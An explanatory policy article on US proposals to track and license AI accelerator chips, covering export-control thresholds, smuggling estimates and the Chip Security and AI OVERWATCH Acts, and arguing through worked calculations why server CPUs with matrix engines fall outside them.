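# Why AI chip tracking and on-chip controls leave out general-purpose CPUs

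## Background: CPUs, accelerators and the proposals to track chips

AI chip tracking and on-chip controls are proposals to govern artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government, or a chip maker working under its rules, would record who owns each advanced AI chip and periodically check where the chip is. The more ambitious versions would also make the chip work fully only while it holds a valid licence. Researchers have discussed these tools as a way to verify treaties, but they came before the US Congress because of smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and many have reached China anyway.

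The proposals cover accelerators, which are chips designed mainly for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The proposals leave out the CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary software in every server, PC and phone. Yet many server CPUs now contain circuits that do the same arithmetic as an accelerator, though more slowly.

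### What the two kinds of chip do

A CPU runs long sequences of varied instructions in which one step often depends on the result of the last. For example, it might read a file, compare two values, and jump elsewhere in the program if they match. It has relatively few powerful processing units, called cores, and much of the circuitry in each core is there to keep such sequences moving. An accelerator has thousands of smaller arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. In an AI server the two work together. According to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), engineers usually offload the heavy computation to AI chips, and a single CPU often coordinates four or more of them.

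That heavy computation is mostly matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The weights form a grid, or matrix, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If a computer passes 1,000 such lists through the layer together, it multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which takes a billion steps by the schoolbook method. Each step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training needs more matrix multiplications to work out how far to change each weight. The pattern is distinctive enough that analysts at RAND, a US research institute, have pointed to the share of multiply-accumulates among a program's instructions as a sign of AI work (reported in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

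Most of those billion steps do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. A matrix engine is a circuit inside a chip that does this by multiplying whole blocks of numbers, known as tiles, in one instruction. Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) put a matrix engine in the cores of many of its Xeon server CPUs, and Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) does the same in CPUs that follow Arm's designs.

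Suppose one tile has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top-left entry of their product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). This takes eight multiplications, each with an addition. A simple CPU core would do them one after another, whereas AMX does them all with a single instruction. SME multiplies the first column of the first tile by the first row of the second, which gives (5, 6) and (15, 18), then adds the product of the second column and second row, (14, 16) and (28, 32), to get the same answer. Real tiles are much bigger. An AMX tile holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, so with 16-bit numbers one instruction can perform 8,192 multiply-accumulates.

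Chip designers had ordinary commercial reasons for adding these circuits. CSET notes that moving data between a CPU and a separate accelerator takes time, and that the delay matters most when a trained model is answering users who expect a quick reply. Code that sends work to a second chip is also harder to write than code that runs only on the CPU.

### How export rules measure a chip

US export rules need a measure of arithmetic speed that works across very different designs. The one they use is total processing performance (TPP), and the Federal Register (2025) prints its definition:

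TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. Including it allows a fair comparison between chips that work best with different number formats, since a circuit can often do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If a chip handles several formats, the highest TPP counts. The manufacturer adds up the figures for all the processing units on the chip and must exclude the gains from skipping zeros, which datasheets often advertise.

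A second measure sets speed against size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die (a single piece of silicon) made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means modern dies. A buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, and a density measure helps catch small, efficient chips that would suit this approach.

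A hypothetical server CPU has 100 cores running at 2 billion cycles per second, and each core has a matrix engine that completes 500 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Together the cores complete 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the TPP is 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200, below the 4,800 at which the strictest tier of the US rules begins. With 1,600 square millimetres of applicable die, the performance density is 2. The arithmetic is the same for a GPU. TPP measures theoretical peak performance, which working software seldom reaches. CSET points out that a CPU reaches its peak only if it stays cool, has all its data already in its registers and never waits for memory.

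### What the controls are for, and how chips get round them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies critical to modernising its military. The concern covers running AI models as well as developing them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy by allowing case-by-case review of exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. In November, BIS (2026) tightened a different part of the system with a rule on remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country's data centre without importing any.

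Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow or, if the first sale needed no licence, that the rules forbid. The way AI chips are made and sold makes this fairly easy. US companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, out of reach of US police and customs officers. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is another chance to divert it. The CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise gives this account in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

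Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar total of about 466,000 chips for those two years, with a 90% confidence interval from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Since one new chip can do the work of several old ones, Epoch AI also converts the total into H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 accelerators. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

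That range is wide because of the method. Epoch AI made one estimate from the export side and another from the Chinese market. For the export estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for allegations that may prove false, and then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it allows for 10% to 80%. For the market estimate, it multiplied a guess at the number of grey-market vendors in China by a guess at how much each one sells.

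Two cases account for nine-tenths of the documented total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the evidence is a gap between the chips it imported and the chips in its data centres.

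Other estimates are similar, but they share sources. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that number to project 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from the same source. Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, presents this gap as consistent with smuggling. It is not proof, since two countries' trade figures can disagree for other reasons. Still, it seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of chips have been diverted, though the evidence doesn't support a much more precise number.

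The routes are easier to document than the volume. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September report for the research organisation C4ADS, traces them using Chinese government records, trade data and company filings. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, through little-known intermediaries and as part of much larger contracts. Another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than the billions in the Epoch AI estimate, and Kondi says they almost certainly understate the flow.

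Kondi's remaining route is corporate ownership. Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports and owners who may have ties to China, is an example of this too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire recounts how suppliers could ship to Megaspeed without a licence because it was formally a Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put the firm on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has since added a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three more countries, citing the risk of diversion. A licence requirement governs the sale but doesn't let BIS see where the chip goes afterwards.

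### The tools on offer

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by late 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. BIS now learns of such gaps from trade data, intelligence, tips, company disclosures and occasional visits abroad. The proposed tools would make these checks routine.

A chip registry records who owns each covered chip (one to which a given rule, bill or proposal applies) and where it is. Owners would have to update it at every sale. On its own, a registry contains only what owners report. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests combining a central registry with location checks.

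Location verification means any method that checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is, from an inspector's visit to a signal over the internet. Ping-based methods measure how long a chip takes to return signed replies to trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance between the chip and the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification for AI chips.

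On-chip licensing goes further because it can stop a chip from working. The chip, or part of it, works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a regulator issues a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of computation, and the owner must then apply for another. Licensing is also further from use. Ansari lists on-chip metering, which would count that computation, among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

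All of these depend on telling chips apart remotely, which is done through attestation. An attestation is a statement from a chip, signed with a key inside it, of which chip it is and what firmware it runs (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware). In the process O'Gara and colleagues describe, a security module on the chip first generates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays inside the module, and the public key goes to the verifier. Later the chip measures parts of itself, for example the firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurements with the private key. The verifier checks the signature against the public key. If it matches, the measurements came from that chip and nobody has altered them on the way. To prevent someone from replaying an old answer, the verifier can send a new random number each time and require the chip to sign that too.

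Without attestation, a registry entry is only as reliable as the serial number on the label. In a ping-based check, a smuggler could leave another device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip that is now in Shenzhen. A licence is of little use if the owner can copy it to a second chip or load firmware that ignores it.

The private key is the weak point, because an adversary with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key and sign whatever they like with it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

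The mathematics of a signature and the formula for TPP both work for CPUs as well as accelerators, but the proposals are designed for accelerators. A company that cannot buy accelerators, or does not want a regulator to know where its accelerators are, can still order server CPUs with matrix engines.

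## Which chips the rules cover and how CPUs fall outside

US law has no general category of "AI chip", so exporters look up each product on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an export control classification number. Advanced computing chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. The main chip bills in Congress build on these two entries, so whether a CPU would be subject to tracking depends first on whether it belongs in 3A090.

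### The test in 3A090

BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, replacing a longer set of conditions with two paragraphs, .a and .b. A chip with at least one digital processing unit meets the performance test if it fits any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
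| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, which puts it in the stricter paragraph .a although its speed is far below 4,800. 4A090, the entry for computers, covers a server if any chip inside it meets the 3A090 limits. It therefore covers the CPUs in an AI server along with the GPUs, but not the same CPUs in a server without GPUs, unless they meet the limits themselves.

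Under a note to 3A090, paragraph .b does not apply to a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and paragraph .a applies to such a chip only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. This is how Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, came under the controls. The note does not exempt server CPUs, which are data-centre products by definition.

Another note lists the kinds of chip that 3A090 includes: GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision and text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, programmable logic chips and custom chips. CPUs are not on the list, which is a good sign that BIS did not have them in mind. But the note uses the word "include", so the list is not exhaustive, and nothing in the 2023 wording exempts CPUs.

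Exporters normally classify their own products. Intel has listed Xeon server CPUs under 5A992, an entry for mass-market products with encryption, because the chips have built-in encryption instructions. That classification alone does not exempt a chip from the China controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains that the original controls also covered 5A992 products that exceeded the performance limits in 3A090. In 2023 BIS replaced its general catch-all with paragraphs ending in .z under nine control numbers. Each paragraph covers products that fit the older entry but also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. When Intel lists a Xeon under plain 5A992, it is in effect judging that the CPU is not a 3A090 chip, but we can't tell from the listing whether that is because of the chip's speed or its type.

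A fast CPU outside 3A090 can still fall under a lighter control. As written in 2022, 3A991.p covered chips not listed elsewhere that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or move at least 150 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff, these chips were subject only to anti-terrorism controls, not to the licence rules for advanced chips going to China.

BIS has also added a test at the factory, where it's hard to know what a chip is for. A 2025 rule added a note to 3A090.a (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Under the note, when a chip factory or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they belong in 3A090.a unless the exporter can overcome the presumption (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The 2025 rule gave three ways to do so, which depend on who designed the chip, who packaged it and how many transistors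 it has. A server CPU is also an advanced logic chip, so the presumption can apply to one, although large US designers such as Intel and AMD have little trouble overcoming it. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) reduced the number of ways open to designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

### The Chip Security Act

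The Chip Security Act would add location checks to this system. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined its scope by control numbers alone. It covered chips under 3A090 or 3A001.z, computers and other products under 4A090 or 4A003.z, and anything under a successor or substantially similar number. It had no exclusion for CPUs, so it would have automatically required tracking for any CPU that BIS put in 3A090.

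The May 2025 text was also the strictest. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would then study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and ways to change how a smuggled chip functions, and would have to impose any it judged appropriate.

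A draft replacement two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the 180 days to a year. It allowed Commerce to narrow the scope to chips marketed for AI data centres. It also listed the mechanisms that would count, a list that later versions kept with small changes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that it can account for its chips and keeps secure control of them
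- ping-based location verification through a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce finds can show a chip's location with significant confidence

Later versions call the company statements "attestations", but they come from people, not chips. Nothing on the list requires a particular chip design. An auditor can count CPUs in a rack as easily as GPUs, so the choice to leave CPUs out does not follow from the mechanisms.

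The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that version slower and less binding than the original. The study of enhanced mechanisms moved from one year after enactment to two, and "shall" has become "may". Commerce then has up to two more years to require the mechanisms, so they could arrive as late as about four years after the bill becomes law. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could move equipment before the auditors arrive. That seems right about the wording, though Commerce could still require short notice by rule.

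In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to complete an assessment and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The committee text that Rehman quotes required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires them only so far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations. The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, but no longer has to. The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

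The June text also changes how the bill treats CPUs. It still defines its scope by control number, now naming 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z numbers and functionally equivalent items. But it adds three exclusions: chips not designed or marketed for data centres, chips that mainly route network traffic, and "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", that are not GPUs or similar products. Neither the May 2025 bill nor the July draft had the CPU exclusion.

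The amendment has a drafting flaw because its duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", which it defines, but its exclusions apply to a "covered integrated circuit", a term it leaves undefined. Read literally, the CPU exclusion narrows a term that the operative clauses never use. BIS would very probably read the exclusion as Congress meant it, but a company relying on it would want the wording fixed.

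### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, from Senator Jim Banks and co-sponsors in both parties, contains the same phrase about CPUs, and it does use "covered integrated circuit" as its defined term. The bill would require a licence for every covered chip that goes to a buyer located or headquartered in a country of concern, a group that includes China and Russia. At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to send Congress the application and a set of national-security certifications.

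The bill has several routes to coverage. A chip counts if it comes under 3A090, 4A090 or a related number, or if it is functionally equivalent to one that does. It also counts if it reaches any of these levels, whatever its control number:

- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a total of 1,700 for the two together

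The compute levels merge paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090. The bandwidth levels are there because a chip running a model for users often spends more time reading the model's weights from memory than calculating with them. Suppose a model has 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 140 gigabytes, and the chip must read every weight once for each word or word fragment it produces. With a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, the chip can produce at most ten words or fragments per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

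Commerce must deny every licence for chips in a higher category, called "restricted". A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it meets one of the ordinary compute levels. Both categories exclude chips that are not for data centres, and both exclude CPUs using the wording above.

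The Commerce Control List has used the term "microprocessor microcircuits" for ordinary processors since long before 3A090 was added. Its appearance here suggests that the drafters wanted to keep a familiar product category out of the new rules.

Both bills now depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three chip measures to it. By October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, The Korea Times, 2026).

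On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the combined text was due within days. The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

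The final wording may differ from the drafts. Faisal describes an OVERWATCH ban of at least 18 months on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, but no such period appears in the U.S. Senate text, so negotiators have evidently changed something. The drafts would tag only a small fraction of exported chips, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, a co-sponsor of OVERWATCH, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

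### A server CPU against the numbers

The calculation below suggests that CPUs are fast enough for the rules to matter, and that their exclusion is not a courtesy to their makers. It is an illustration, not an official classification. It uses the specifications of Intel's Xeon 6980P, a 128-core server CPU from 2024, and assumes 2,300 square millimetres of applicable die.

Intel gives the speed of AMX as 1,024 operations per core per cycle on 16-bit numbers, which is 512 multiply-accumulates. The chip's base clock is 2.0 billion cycles per second (2.0 GHz). So:

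Multiply-accumulates per second = 128 × 512 × 2.0 billion ≈ 131.07 trillion

TPP = 2 × 131.07 × 16 ≈ 4,194

Performance density = 4,194 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 1.8

The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers. A TPP of 4,194 is below 4,800, but it is above 2,400 and the density is above 1.6, so without the exclusion, the OVERWATCH bill would cover this CPU at its base clock. This would be true even if the die area were somewhat larger than assumed, because the density would fall below 1.6 only if the applicable area were more than about 2,620 square millimetres.

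Like most CPUs, this one can run faster than its base clock when power and cooling allow. Intel lists speeds of 3.2 GHz with all cores active and 3.9 GHz at most. The result changes with clock speed as follows:

| Assumed clock | TPP | Performance density | Compute levels met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GHz | 3,146 | 1.4 | none |
| 2.0 GHz (base) | 4,194 | 1.8 | 2,400 with density 1.6 |
| 3.2 GHz (all cores) | 6,711 | 2.9 | 4,800; 2,400 with density 1.6 |
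| 3.9 GHz (maximum) | 8,179 | 3.6 | all three |

The chip's TPP passes 4,800 at about 2.3 GHz. The official calculation would probably use a speed above the base clock, because TPP measures the theoretical peak. A CPU tends to run below its advertised maximum during sustained matrix work, so the 3.9 GHz row is a high estimate. Even so, the chip would fall below all the compute levels only at speeds under about 1.75 GHz, which is lower than its base clock.

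The bandwidth test is less clear. The CPU has 12 memory channels, which carry about 845 gigabytes per second with the fastest memory it supports, well below the U.S. Senate bill's memory limit of 1,400. It also has 96 lanes for connecting other devices, which carry about 384 gigabytes per second in each direction. Adding these to the memory bandwidth gives a total of about 1,230 if one direction counts, or 1,610 if both do, still under the 1,700 limit. But the total goes over if the links to a second CPU in the same server also count. The bill does not define interconnect bandwidth, so any of these readings is possible. Intel's older Xeon Max, a CPU with high-bandwidth memory in its package, clearly exceeds the memory limit, with a peak memory rate of about 1,640 gigabytes per second.

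Without the exclusion, each Chinese purchase of a CPU like this one would need a licence and a notice to Congress. If a CPU with the same TPP and density were first sold after 1 January 2026, it would count as restricted, and Commerce would have to refuse every licence. Under the present rules, the same calculations place the chip in 3A090.b at 2.0 GHz and in 3A090.a at 3.2 GHz. It falls outside 3A090 only if the entry is read to exclude CPUs or the inputs differ from those assumed here.

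### Exclusion by number and exclusion by name

A numerical limit exempts CPUs only while they stay under it. Intel's 60-core Xeon 8490H, from January 2023, has a TPP of about 1,870 by the same method at its base clock of 1.9 GHz. The 128-core chip more than doubled that in under two years, mostly because it has more cores. CPUs looked safely exempt when the drafting of 3A090 began, but if Congress had relied on numbers alone, some would have exceeded the limit before the bills reached a vote.

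Matrix engines are now raising the TPP of CPUs much as multimedia instructions once raised scores on an older measure, composite theoretical performance. The US used that measure for years, and its formula counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors then gained multimedia instructions that did a great deal of this arithmetic. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS found that including these operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by as much as a factor of two, and it changed the formula. Arithmetic on short numbers was irrelevant in 2006 because the concern was scientific computing, but it is the capability that matters for AI. BIS therefore could not dismiss a CPU's matrix operations as irrelevant, although it could reasonably doubt that buyers will get near the theoretical peak.

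Chipmakers can also redesign their chips to avoid numeric limits. The 2022 version of 3A090 had a condition on the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them outside the rule. BIS dropped that condition when it rewrote the rule in 2023.

The OVERWATCH bill excludes CPUs by name and sets no performance limit on the exclusion, so a CPU with ten times the TPP of today's would remain outside the rules as long as it was still a CPU. The exclusion would also be hard to undo. The bill lets Commerce add or change "technical parameters", but only with a majority vote of an interagency committee, and only from 24 months after it gives Congress a required AI strategy. The CPU clause is a product category, not a technical parameter, so removing it would most likely take another Act. BIS could still use its general powers to add CPUs to 3A090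 and require licences for them, or control particular buyers through end-use rules. But the bill's own licence procedure would not apply to those CPUs, and under the June amendment neither would the location checks.

The argument for exempting CPUs by name is that it gives buyers and makers of ordinary servers certainty, and spares BIS from revising a threshold with every new generation of CPU. The drawback is that the scope of the exemption then depends on what counts as a CPU.

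### Chips that are partly CPU and partly GPU

Some products that combine a CPU and a GPU are easy to classify. Nvidia's Grace Hopper puts the two on one module as separate chips. The GPU is a covered chip by itself, and OVERWATCH extends to any product that contains a covered chip, so it covers the whole module. The processor in an ordinary laptop often has a small GPU on the same silicon, but its maker does not design or market it for data centres, so it falls outside the rules regardless of what else it contains.

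AMD's MI300A is a more direct test of the wording because it combines 24 CPU cores and a large GPU in a single package. It performs about 980 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,700. The sensible reading keeps it in scope, although calling it a microprocessor would be partly accurate. The clause excludes only microprocessors that are not GPUs or similar products, and nearly all of this chip's arithmetic speed comes from its GPU.

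A chip with no GPU, but with matrix engines that make it nearly as fast as one, is much harder to classify. Neither bill defines "similar products". The phrase could mean products similar in design, with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, in which case a CPU would remain exempt however large its matrix engines became. It could also mean products similar in use, so that any processor bought mainly for AI arithmetic would count. The inclusion clause in OVERWATCH uses a different phrase, "functionally equivalent or substantially similar", and a lawyer could argue that Congress would have repeated "functionally equivalent" if it had meant function in both places.

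The broad reading also fits poorly with today's server CPUs. The clause gives CPUs as its leading example of what to exclude, but if AMX were enough to make a Xeon "similar" to a GPU, the exclusion would not cover many of the CPUs it most obviously describes. A Xeon used mostly to run databases is probably excluded on either reading.

It is unclear how to classify a processor that can run an operating system but that hardly anyone would buy for that purpose. Intel's many-core Xeon Phi is an example. Intel first sold it as a co-processor on an add-in card, then in 2016 released a version that could start up and run a server by itself, and later adapted the line for deep learning. Under 3A090's list of chip types, the card is plainly a co-processor, while the standalone version could count as a CPU. If the exclusion becomes law, a designer who wants to sell AI hardware to China will have a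 reason to build something similar and call it a CPU. The company would classify the chip first, and BIS would have to decide whether to challenge that classification.

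## Why accelerators are easier to govern than CPUs

Researchers advised governments to exclude ordinary processors from controls before the bills in Congress excluded them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling AI through its hardware. Its first proposed safeguard is to "Exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance", where "compute" means computing power. Its argument is about accelerators, but much of it also applies to server CPUs. The part that applies least is about what people use the chips for.

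### The case for controlling accelerators

Developing an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a government has little hope of recalling them once they are public. A chip is a physical object, and while one company is using it nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this makes computing power a good target:

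- Large AI clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws over 25 megawatts, before counting the cooling.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it.
- Officials can count chips and compare their speeds.
- Few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

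They add that AI chips are so rare that rules for them need affect little else. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors, similarly says in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one "in your washing machine" than to those the export controls cover.

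*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system for accelerators. Firmware on each chip would occasionally copy the model weights in its memory and record a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data. The owner would keep the copies and a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and check that the owner's records account for them. To know which chips exist, they would need a directory that records each chip's owners from the factory onward.

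Shavit limits the system to data-centre accelerators because the largest training runs effectively require them, and because enforcing rules on all hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The ethical objection is a good reason to leave out laptops and phones, but it hardly applies to a data centre full of Xeon servers. In Shavit's design, the CPU is part of the monitoring equipment. It stores the copied weights, and if an accelerator lacks the necessary security hardware, a CPU permanently attached to it could do the logging.

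Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three reasons to track chips rather than rely on looking for data centres: secret data centres may be hard to find, developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, and AI chips are closer than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate. The last reason doesn't apply to CPUs, because an inspector who locates a CPU learns very little about whether anyone is using it for AI.

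### Factories and designers

Modern server CPUs come from the same small group of advanced factories as accelerators. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better. A government that could count accelerators as they leave these factories could also count CPUs.

Accelerators differ from CPUs in what happens after the silicon is made. An accelerator usually needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed right beside the processor, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A regulator can therefore single out AI chips more easily by tracking memory and packaging than by tracking logic dies, most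 of which go into other products.

CSET describes US guidance that required chip factories to screen customers' designs for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, and to investigate any design with both. CSET judged this check far less effective for CPUs because very few of them contain HBM.

CPU design is, if anything, more concentrated than AI chip design. Most AI chips have a custom instruction set, the list of commands that software can give a processor. CSET notes that almost all CPUs rely on designs or instruction sets from Intel, AMD, Arm or suppliers of RISC-V. A government could control the licences for these. But RISC-V is an open standard that anyone may build on, and China has its own CPU designers, including Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon.

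China has also shown that it can replace US CPUs when it has to. When export controls kept Intel's Xeons out of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, the builders used a Chinese processor, the SW26010, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years (Flynn 2020, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*). This is only one supercomputer, not a whole market, and Chinese companies design accelerators too. Still, Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practicable is getting shorter, and it may be closer to its end for CPU design.

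### Buyers, prices and uses

Accelerators are expensive and need a great deal of power and cooling, so data-centre operators buy most of them. Shavit considers these companies well suited to recording transfers and receiving inspectors, and would exempt the few individual buyers. Large companies are also major buyers of server CPUs. GII Research's *Data Center Chip Market* names cloud providers as the biggest customers in 2025 for data-centre chips, a category that includes CPUs. But the rest of the CPU market is much more scattered, because hospitals, banks, universities and small firms run their own servers.

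Tracking adds proportionally less to the cost of an expensive chip. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that the industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025 at an average of $0.74, or about $777 billion in total. It forecast that generative-AI chips would bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026 from fewer than 20 million units. Even at 2025's total revenue, that would be over $19,000 per chip, though the category may include memory and other parts sold with the accelerator. A few dollars of record-keeping would hardly matter at that price, or for top server CPUs, which list for more than $10,000, but it would matter for a cheap CPU.

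The strongest reason to leave CPUs out is what they are used for. Accelerators also have uses outside AI. Shavit mentions climate modelling, and admits that there is no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training a neural network. Shavit proposes exempting some accelerators until someone finds a reliable method. If CPUs were covered too, nearly all of their work would need an exemption.

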